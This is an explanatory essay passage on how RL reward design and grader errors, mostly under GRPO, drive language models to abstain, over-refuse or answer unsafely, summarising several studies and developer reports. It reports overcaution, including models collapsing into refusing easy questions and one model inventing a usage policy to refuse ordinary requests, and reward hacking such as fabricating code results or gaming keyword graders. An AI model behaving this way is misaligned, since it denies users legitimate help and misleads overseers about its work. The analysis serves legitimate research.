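If a correct answer earns +1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above a threshold of one half. If a wrong answer also earns 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right is worth making. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that common benchmarks, and GRPO rewards based on them, give no credit for declining. In general, if a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. A penalty of 4 should make a model answer only when it has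 at least an 80% chance of being right.

GRPO can move this threshold because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a policy declines so often that a group of eight contains only one answer, that answer's advantage is +2.65 or −2.65 whatever the penalty, as in refusal training. On average, training then encourages answering whenever p is above one half, so a penalty of 4 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and checked it by training a small answer-or-decline module on top of a frozen language model. In that experiment, the size of the penalty stopped mattering once answers became rare.

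When a group has only two distinct scores, the size of the gap between them also has no effect on GRPO's advantages. The exact reward for declining therefore affects the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and declines.

### Training on correctness alone

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only correct answers earned a reward. After training, all four models declined unanswerable questions less often, which is the "tax" in the title. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

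The team then replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which another model made by changes such as deleting a necessary fact. On these, declining earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. Replacing 10% of the problems had these effects:

| Model | Declines unanswerable word problems: 0%, 10% replaced | Declines unanswerable factual questions: 0%, 10% | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics): 0%, 10% |
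|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% |

Shi and colleagues used PPO, but switching to GRPO wouldn't remove the incentive to guess. If a group contains a right answer, declining gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. If it doesn't, every response scores 0, so every advantage is 0.

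They conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The reward trained the models to spot defective questions. It didn't directly train them to recognise those limits, because declining an answerable problem earned no more than getting it wrong. The factual test is also weak evidence, since all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

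The share of unanswerable problems in training acts as a weight on the reward for declining. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is defective. If the chance that it is defective is u, and the model solves sound problems with probability p, its expected reward is u for declining and (1 − u)p for answering. When u is 10%, declining has the higher expected reward only if p is below 11%, but when u is 50% it does for almost any p. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this. Replacing 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect on declining. Replacing half raised declining on unanswerable questions to about 95% but lowered average accuracy on answerable ones from about 55% to 45%.

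### Giving declining its own reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to compare a two-level reward with a three-level one. Under the two-level reward, a correct answer earned +1 and everything else, including declining, earned −1. The three-level reward raised the score for declining to 0. If one response in a group of two is wrong and the other declines, the two-level reward gives both an advantage of zero, while the three-level reward encourages declining.

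The experiments trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a language model judging the answers. The table shows the CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it received retrieved documents along with the questions, and includes two further runs with different rewards for declining.

| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
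| Original model, no training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (two-level) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (three-level) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from two reward levels to three lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20 points, so the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Wei and colleagues consider 0 the best reward for declining, but their main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is the average of the three-level reward and so also counts declining as 0. A developer who thought wrong answers much worse than declining might prefer a reward of +0.5 for declining.

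The table also allows a rough check of the threshold. If the model followed it exactly, the questions it started declining between two settings would have success rates between the two thresholds. Raising the reward for declining from 0 to +0.5 increased declines by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. This implies a success rate of 63% on the newly declined questions, within the predicted 50% to 75%. The step from −1 to −0.5 also fits, at 17%, but the step from −0.5 to 0 gives 13%, below the predicted 25% to 50%. Training also changes how well a model answers, so an exact match would be surprising.

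Wei and colleagues also identified questions that the original model failed in all 256 attempts and raised the reward for declining them to +1. This lowered the average share of wrong answers on four tests from 47.7% to 38.3% when added to the two-level reward, but made no improvement when added to the three-level reward. They suggest that the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned. GRPO's cancellation also helps explain the lack of improvement, because rewards of +1 and 0 for declining produce identical advantages in a group of only wrong answers and declines, so the change could have little effect.

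### How sharply models switch

In 2026, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for declining on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They used GRPO with groups of eight, and +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct, wrong, declined | Qwen3 4B: correct, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
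| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27%, 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10.3%, 41% |

Granite went from almost always answering to mostly declining as the reward for declining rose from −0.25 to 0. A model that cannot predict which questions it will get right should answer everything until the threshold passes its average accuracy, and then answer nothing. Granite's accuracy without the option to decline was 46.8%, so it switched about where this reasoning predicts. Qwen's was 67.5%, and it still answered more than half the questions at the highest reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

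The starting policy mattered as much as the reward. Jha and colleagues first trained another copy of Granite to imitate "I don't know" answers on questions it had got wrong. After GRPO, this copy declined 4% to 8% of the time at every reward from −0.5 to +0.1. On open-ended mathematics, the original Granite almost never declined before training, and GRPO with a reward of −0.25 left its rate at zero. Its groups of sampled answers would rarely have included a decline to reinforce.

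Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL on three models and tested them on three sets of factual questions. They set the reward for declining at −0.5, 0 or +0.5, and the choice made little difference to how often the models answered. The answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B answered 19–20% of the questions in one set and 77–79% in another, whichever reward it was trained with.

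GRPO's cancellation could explain this if few groups contained right answers, wrong answers and declines together. Such groups may be less common when a model has to recall a name or date than when it can guess among four options. This might be why the models that Jha and colleagues trained responded much more strongly to a similar range of rewards.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes varying the reward for declining with the difficulty of the question. The reward is +1 when every attempted answer in the group fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Declining still scores higher than answering only when fewer than half the attempts succeed, so the threshold doesn't move, but the difference in reward is larger on either side of it.

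### When a model stops answering what it knows

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) calculated before training how large the penalty for a wrong answer should have to be for declining to earn more reward on average than answering. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right on 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it attempted, so they predicted a switch at 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained it with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With penalties of about 0.6 and 1.9, the model declined 1% to 3% of test problems. At 2.9, above the predicted point, it still declined only 6%, because within 40 steps its accuracy rose past 75%, the level above which answering earns more than declining at that penalty. At 9.4, it declined at least 99%.

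At that highest penalty, the model even declined problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The threshold applies to each question separately, but the same parameters control declining on all of them, which could explain this. Che and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything lost reward overall. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%, though it still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

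The average reward rises during such a collapse, because a model that answers nothing scores 0 instead of losing points. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse, because its pull towards answering weakens as answers become rare, as does the reward's. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 updates. Che and colleagues designed the mixture to cause the collapse and made the model choose between answering and declining with its first token, so ordinary training may be less prone to collapse. They note that TruthRL's penalty of 1 already has a threshold of one half, and that answering all of TruthRL's questions may not have been a losing strategy.

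One alternative is to train only for accuracy and decide afterwards which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues did this with a separate classifier that estimated, from the model's internal activations, whether an answer was right. Their method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions. A developer can adjust the classifier's threshold without retraining. Stating the threshold in the prompt seems less dependable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained this way hardly responded to the number they were given.

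### From unknown answers to harmful ones

The collapse on easy questions closely resembles a problem in safety training, where learning to refuse harmful prompts can make a model refuse harmless ones. The abrupt switches and the dependence on the starting policy should also occur there, because they come from the reward calculation and not from the subject of the questions.

The predictions are harder to transfer to safety training. Bottman and Oblomkov could measure their model's success rate before training and calculate the penalty at which it should switch. The equivalent in safety training is the chance that an answer does harm, and a grader has to judge that because there is no answer key. A poor grader can spoil the result even when there is an answer key. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of questions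 and got none right, probably because the rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

Every wrong answer in these experiments also received the same penalty, whereas a mistake about a lock is usually less serious than one about a pathogen. If a good answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, answering is justified at a 50% chance of being safe when a mistake loses 1 point, but only at 99% when it loses 99. A developer could include different penalties in the reward, but GRPO would lose the difference between them in any group with only two distinct scores.

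## Errors in the graders that supply the reward

A grader that misjudges which answers are refusals, or which are harmful, can give the model an incentive to refuse. Under GRPO, the damage depends less on the number of mistakes than on which kinds of answer they affect.

### Detecting refusals

The simplest graders match stock phrases, such as "I cannot", "I don't" and "an AI language model" in the list from *Think Before Refusal* (2025). These lists can mistake sympathy for refusal, as with GPT-4's condolences for a dead hamster. *sudoLLM* (2025) reports the same problem with medical advice. The lists can also miss refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes how some Chinese models respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or leaving out the requested information, without using any refusal phrase.

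A trained classifier learns the distinction from labeled answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that publicly available classifiers are trained on generic data and may miss how a particular application words its refusals. A reward model returns only a number, so a low score doesn't show whether the answer was a refusal, overly cautious or poor. It can also make one kind of error far more often than another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

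Prompted language models grade clear cases well. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o's labels matched a person's on 248 of 250 answers, and the other two differed only on whether a refusal was partial or full. But a judge model may refuse to grade an alarming exchange, which is why *Think Before Refusal* combined phrase matching with human review.

Answers that decline the exact request but offer something else are harder to label, because researchers define refusal differently. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) instructs its judge not to count such an answer as a refusal if it gives alternatives or general advice. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instructs its judge to count an answer that offers only alternatives as a refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) has a separate label, "safe partial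 compliance". If a reward penalizes refusals, the same answer could therefore be penalized with one judge but not with another.

Qwen published error rates for the refusal detector in its hybrid reward, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The detector's *recall*, the share of real refusals it catches, was 98.4% on the WildGuardTest benchmark and 98.9% on XSTest. Its *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really are refusals, was only 83.3% on WildGuardTest and 90.7% on XSTest, so about 17% and 9% of the answers it flagged were not refusals.

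A refusal detector's precision can fall as training succeeds, because fewer refusals remain to be caught. If half the responses in a test are refusals, a detector with 98.4% recall and 83.3% precision wrongly flags about 20% of the responses that aren't refusals. By the earlier condition for grader error, a refusal penalty would then keep only 79% of its intended strength. If the policy later refuses 10% of the time and the detector's error rates stay the same, precision falls to 36%, and almost two-thirds of the penalties would go to responses that weren't refusals.

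### Deciding what is harmful

Guard models are classifiers that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Qwen compared several on public benchmarks using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number up to 100:

| Guard model | Aegis (prompts) | OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | SafeRLHF (answers) | XSTest (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5 | 79.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 |
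| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 90.8 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 76.3 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 92.4 |

WildGuard agrees well with the labels in Aegis but is too strict for OpenAI Moderation, whose labels are more permissive. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma show the reverse pattern. Much of this disagreement is about the rules themselves, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove it. Qwen found the inconsistency greater for prompts than for answers. This affects rewards that treat harmful and harmless prompts differently, because they depend on the prompt labels.

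The Qwen3Guard team labeled a training example "controversial" when strict and permissive classifiers disagreed about whether it was safe. In early experiments, they had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the classifier more permissive. They used this effect to train strict and permissive classifiers on each half of the data, then used those classifiers to label the other half. Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe.

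Qwen's safety-only reward used the strict reading, which scored controversial answers 0. Suppose a policy writes four refusals and four careful answers to a question about how burglars defeat locks, and the classifier labels the careful answers controversial. The refusals then get an advantage of +1 and the answers get −1. Under the loose reading, all eight would score 1, so there would be no training signal.

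Adding a helpfulness score doesn't necessarily solve this. With a safety weight of 3, a helpfulness weight of 1 and no refusal penalty, a refusal scores 3. A helpful but controversial answer scores 1 under the strict reading and 4 under the loose one. Half marks for safety would give it 2.5, so refusing would still score higher. The strict reading is right for a developer whose rules forbid such answers, but otherwise it trains the model to over-refuse.

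Whether controversial answers count as unsafe may also affect Qwen's comparison of its two rewards for Qwen3-4B. The hybrid reward caps the scores of "unsafe" answers, but the formula doesn't show whether that includes controversial ones. If it doesn't, the hybrid reward was also more lenient about safety, which could explain part of the large difference in refusals.

### What models learned to exploit

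Yao and colleagues used a short list of phrases, such as "I cannot" and "unable to", to detect refusals in all their safety rewards for questions about images. An answer that apologized and then gave harmful instructions would earn the points for refusing. A harmless answer containing "if you are unable to open the window" would also count as a refusal.

The first reward mostly scored the choice between refusing and answering, as shown earlier, and the second added points for overlap with a reference answer:

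r = 0.5 × (score for refusing or answering) + 3 × √(share of the reference's words in the answer) + small terms for length and repetition

The third also gave points for mentioning things visible in the image, again by matching words, and deducted points for words found in neither the reference nor the list of visible things. On prompts that were clearly harmless or clearly risky, the larger judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, found reward hacking in these shares of the outputs:

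| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or answering | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference words | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference and image words | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The models refused needlessly, gave generic answers, and mentioned objects without using what the image showed. Larger models exploited the rewards less, but the first reward still made 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse than before reward training. Matching image words increased reward hacking at every model size.

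Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only if the grader can check it reliably. In a separate experiment, a judge model checked whether answers were grounded in the image, and reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, that experiment used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the grader.

#### GRPO and other algorithms

The team also compared algorithms using a deliberately bad reward that did not depend on whether the prompt was harmful. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else earned −1. Answers also lost half a point for every five words beyond the first fifteen.

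Across the tested model sizes, the reward hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, below GRPO's rate at that size.

Yao and colleagues say GRPO is resistant because its normalization dilutes extreme rewards. The arithmetic partly supports this. Under their reward, an ordinary answer of 100 words scores −9.5. In a group with four such answers and four copies of the refusal sentence, GRPO gives advantages of ±1, while standard RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives ±8.3. But because the RLOO runs had much larger advantages, rescaling the rewards might have narrowed the gap. Normalization also can't explain DAPO's poor result on the smallest model, because DAPO divides by the standard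 deviation too. The refusal sentence remains the highest-scoring answer to every prompt under any of these algorithms.

### Replacing the judge with rules

Rong and colleagues tried to avoid a learned judge during training. Their models label the image, the text and the combination of the two as safe or unsafe, then either answer or refuse. The reward is

r = F × (0.5T + 0.5B)

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. T is 0 if the model mislabels the combination of image and text. If that label is correct, T is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each correct label on the image alone and the text alone. B is 1 if the combination's label is correct and the model refuses or answers as that label requires. On a harmless prompt with every label correct, the model therefore receives a reward of 1 for answering and 0.5 for refusing.

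These rules still depend on a learned judge, because GPT-5 supplied the correct labels for the 3,000 training examples. It scored each example's safety from 0 to 10, and the team discarded examples with middling scores or low confidence. This filtering made the labels more reliable but probably removed many of the borderline prompts on which over-refusal is most likely.

The rules also detect refusals by searching for keywords, including "unsafe" and "not allowed". If a user asks how to set up the ladder in a photograph and the model warns that it looks unsafe, the answer counts as a refusal and loses half the reward. No part of the reward measures whether an answer is useful.

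Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average safety score on three tests of disguised or harmful requests rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100, and its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 21% to 20%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 90.6 to 99.2 and refusals fell from 27% to 24.3%. Imitation training on another safety dataset, VLGuard, made both models refuse at least 95% of the harmless prompts.

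GPT-4o-mini judged these tests, but it was instructed to treat phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately" as signs of refusal. The over-refusal test therefore shared a weakness with the training reward, and a model that had only learned to avoid those phrases on harmless prompts would appear to over-refuse less than it did. Rong and colleagues also didn't train a model with a learned judge as the grader, so the experiment doesn't show that rules work better.

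### Testing with the grader used in training

If the grader used in training also scores the test, as in HydroX AI's experiment, the answers it overrates look like improvements.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a checklist of criteria for each answer. One model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded them for evaluation only.

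When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the scores it gave kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. On the original model's answers, it had disagreed with the panel's majority on only 17% of the medical criteria. But of the medical criteria it newly marked as satisfied during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A grader's error rate on a fixed set of answers can therefore be much lower than its error rate on the answers that training produces. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger training grader, the share of newly satisfied criteria that all three panel members rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

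Qwen avoided testing with Qwen3Guard for this reason and used two other judges instead. One of them, Qwen3-235B, wasn't fully independent, because a version of it had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. It was still the harsher of the two.

A judge that played no part in training can make the same mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against a small judge that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B. The model learned to refuse ordinary requests by inventing a usage policy that prohibited them, then adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both scored these replies highly. On a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's replies to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

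Adding more general judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In Liu and colleagues' case, a count of refusals on harmless prompts should have exposed the problem, because it measures something different from general quality.

### What comparison within a group cancels

GRPO ignores a constant added to every reward, so it cancels an error that shifts every score in a group equally. It doesn't cancel an error that affects only one kind of answer. Take four refusals of a harmless prompt and four good answers to it, with a safety weight of 3 and a helpfulness weight of 1:

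| Grader's error | Rewards: refusal, answer | Advantages: refusal, answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4 | −1, +1 |
| Safety score 0.5 too low for everything | 1.5, 2.5 | −1, +1 |
| Safety score 0.5 too low for answers only | 3, 2.5 | +1, −1 |

Random mistakes are less damaging. Suppose a grader that returns 0 or 1 accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. Right answers then score higher on average by

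J = 1 − a − b

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training with group normalization improves accuracy when J is positive and reduces it when J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors mostly slow learning, but Gupta and Joshi note that these errors can also lower final accuracy when training is short or includes a KL penalty.

J can be negative on some prompts even when the grader is accurate on average, as with the earlier grader that reacts to the word "kill". Suppose a safety-only grader accepts 99% of refusals (a = 0.99) and rejects 40% of good answers (b = 0.40) on questions about killing a Python process. J is then −0.39, so training favors refusing those questions.

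#### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of grader errors by adding faults to an accurate checker for arithmetic problems and training models with DAPO. One model reached 85.6% accuracy with the accurate checker. Its accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly". When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code and make up the result.

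The damage from grader errors depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded pattern and whether that pattern usually went with right or wrong answers. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. Refusals of harmless prompts carry a high risk on both counts, since they are always wrong and a cautious model may already produce them often.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm in these experiments. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. But in refusal training, a model whose good answers are rejected has the easier option of refusing, which gets the full safety score, so wrong rejections are probably more harmful there than in arithmetic.

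Larger groups don't correct errors that a grader makes consistently. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's errors within a group. By a standard formula, eight answers with that correlation provide about as much independent information as 1.7 answers. Some of the correlation may arise because certain problems are harder. But if a grader consistently underrates real answers compared with refusals, sampling 64 answers instead of eight makes the estimated difference between them more precise without removing the bias.

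In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the accurate checker every tenth step mostly repaired the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. To apply this to over-refusal, developers would need to measure the error rates separately for refusals and real answers to the same harmless prompts.

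## What developers disclose and how released models behave

The best evidence of how safety and helpfulness entered a released model's training is the developer's own account. People who test the model, unlike researchers who write the reward for a controlled experiment, see only its answers, which many different rewards could have produced. Even a tester who knew that the developer had used GRPO with a weighted sum of rewards couldn't infer the weights from its answers, because a higher helpfulness weight, a higher refusal penalty and a smaller share of harmful prompts can all reduce refusals.

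### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed GRPO and used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of training. The model first imitated a few thousand examples, then practised reasoning with GRPO. Next it imitated a mixture of reasoning and other examples, before a second round of GRPO that covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. A version of the paper later appeared in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reviewers' comments led the team to clarify what data it had used and how safe the model was.

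In the second round, rules checked the answers to mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Every other prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and a separate reward model for each dataset scored the responses:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared each pair four times in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winners and losers. This reward model scores only the final summary that follows the reasoning.
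- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores the whole response, including the reasoning.

DeepSeek scores each prompt for either safety or helpfulness, so its method has no weighted sum of the two. GRPO largely cancels the scale of each score, though the score's size still matters relative to two small extra rewards for correct formatting and for reasoning in the right language. The balance between safety and helpfulness therefore depends mainly on how many prompts come from each dataset. DeepSeek had 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 safety questions, so safety made up about 15% of the two together. In TARS, which also gave each prompt a single reward, the share of safety prompts largely determined how much the model refused.

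Under this design, a careful, useful answer to a safety prompt earns no more reward than a flat refusal if the safety model rates both as equally safe. The model being trained then has to learn to be useful from the helpfulness prompts and apply that to the safety prompts.

Guo and colleagues scored only the summary for helpfulness so that the grader would interfere less with the reasoning. But a high score for the summary also reinforces the reasoning before it, because both get the same advantage.

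Two of the published settings affect how easily a model can stop refusing. The team set the clipping limit ε to 10 instead of the more usual 0.2, which leaves far more room to reinforce the rare first words of a real answer. In the second round, the team also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. This works against the first setting, because a lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, so a model that usually refuses a prompt will answer it less often. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, a model that answers a borderline prompt 5% of the time at a temperature of 1 answers only 1.5% of the time at 0.7. The chance that a group of 16 responses contains at least one answer falls from 56% to 21%.

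The second round lasted 1,700 steps, but the team used the helpfulness and safety models only in the last 400, because longer training against learned reward models led to reward hacking. Over the whole round, the model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the improvement, because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made using Arena-Hard's own judging instructions.

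The paper rates the finished model's safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and says that a separate risk-control system raises it considerably. Neither result shows what the 12,000 safety prompts contributed, because the same training round also trained helpfulness and reasoning.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies the two scores. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 was given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It gave full instructions when the prompt read like an engineering problem, but refused when the prompt began by asking how to do it.

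Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response, which are a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. Training by reward follows, with

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer within OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can raise this score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safe that serves the user's needs. Both graders receive only the prompt and the final answer, whereas DeepSeek's safety model also receives the reasoning.

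The main text doesn't name the algorithm that turns these rewards into updates, so the results are not evidence about GRPO. The calculation used for the other formulas still works for this one. In the three-answer model, the product gives 0 for a flat refusal, 1 for safe help and 0 for unsafe help. A weighted sum with equal weights gives 1, 2 and 1. Each reward is higher by 1, so GRPO would treat the two sets identically. The product therefore behaves like a weighted sum with k = 1, where refusal and unsafe help tie. Apart from this constant difference, the two formulas give different results only for answers that fall short on both scores.

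So the credit for indirect help matters more than multiplication in explaining why a model would decline harmful requests well. Suppose a policy responds to a harmful prompt with four flat refusals, two refusals that offer useful alternatives and two harmful answers. If the alternatives earn a helpfulness score of 0.5, the rewards for the three response types are 0, 0.5 and 0, and GRPO would give them advantages of −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58, respectively. If the grader counted only direct help, all eight rewards would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal.

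The product also weakens the incentive to refuse when the safety grader makes mistakes. A flat refusal of a harmless question earns nothing, so answering has the higher expected reward as long as the grader sometimes rates a good answer as safe. Under a weighted sum, refusing can have the higher expected reward if the grader errs often.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness strictly within the policy, but their formula allows some trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A full answer with a minor violation might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.8. A more careful answer with scores of 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. The first answer therefore gets a higher reward unless the grader scores its safety below 0.6. The formula has no weight to adjust, so the balance depends on how harshly the grader scores minor violations.

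#### Comparison with refusal training

The team compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. "Dual-use" prompts are those with both legitimate and harmful uses. The table shows how the models with safe-completion training compared with the others:

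| Kind of prompt | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | about the same | slightly higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | about the same | more than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

On the team's helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, and the training reward gave credit for the same things. A model can therefore gain a point or two on malicious prompts by declining more usefully, so the large gain on those prompts doesn't mean that the model complied more.

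When the models with safe-completion training gave unsafe answers, those answers were less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled model was as safe as its refusal-trained counterpart on these prompts and about half a point more helpful. But it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

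Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, agreed with the general pattern. They rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, and could call a pair equally helpful:

| Reviewers' judgment | Controlled pair: refusal training, safe-completions | o3, GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87%, 90% | 85%, 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30%, 53% | 32%, 56% |

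This is good evidence that the training method as a whole works better than refusal training. It doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because the models in the controlled comparison were also trained to imitate different examples. The main comparison measures helpfulness rather than how often the models refuse harmless prompts, so its results can't be compared with over-refusal rates from XSTest or OR-Bench.

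OpenAI also changed its rules. Its earlier policy was for the model to refuse requests that resembled asking for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. A change like this reduces refusals without changing the reward formula, because the grader applies a different definition of "safe".

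### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's description of a model's safety tests, usually published at release. It mostly covers the model's behavior. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

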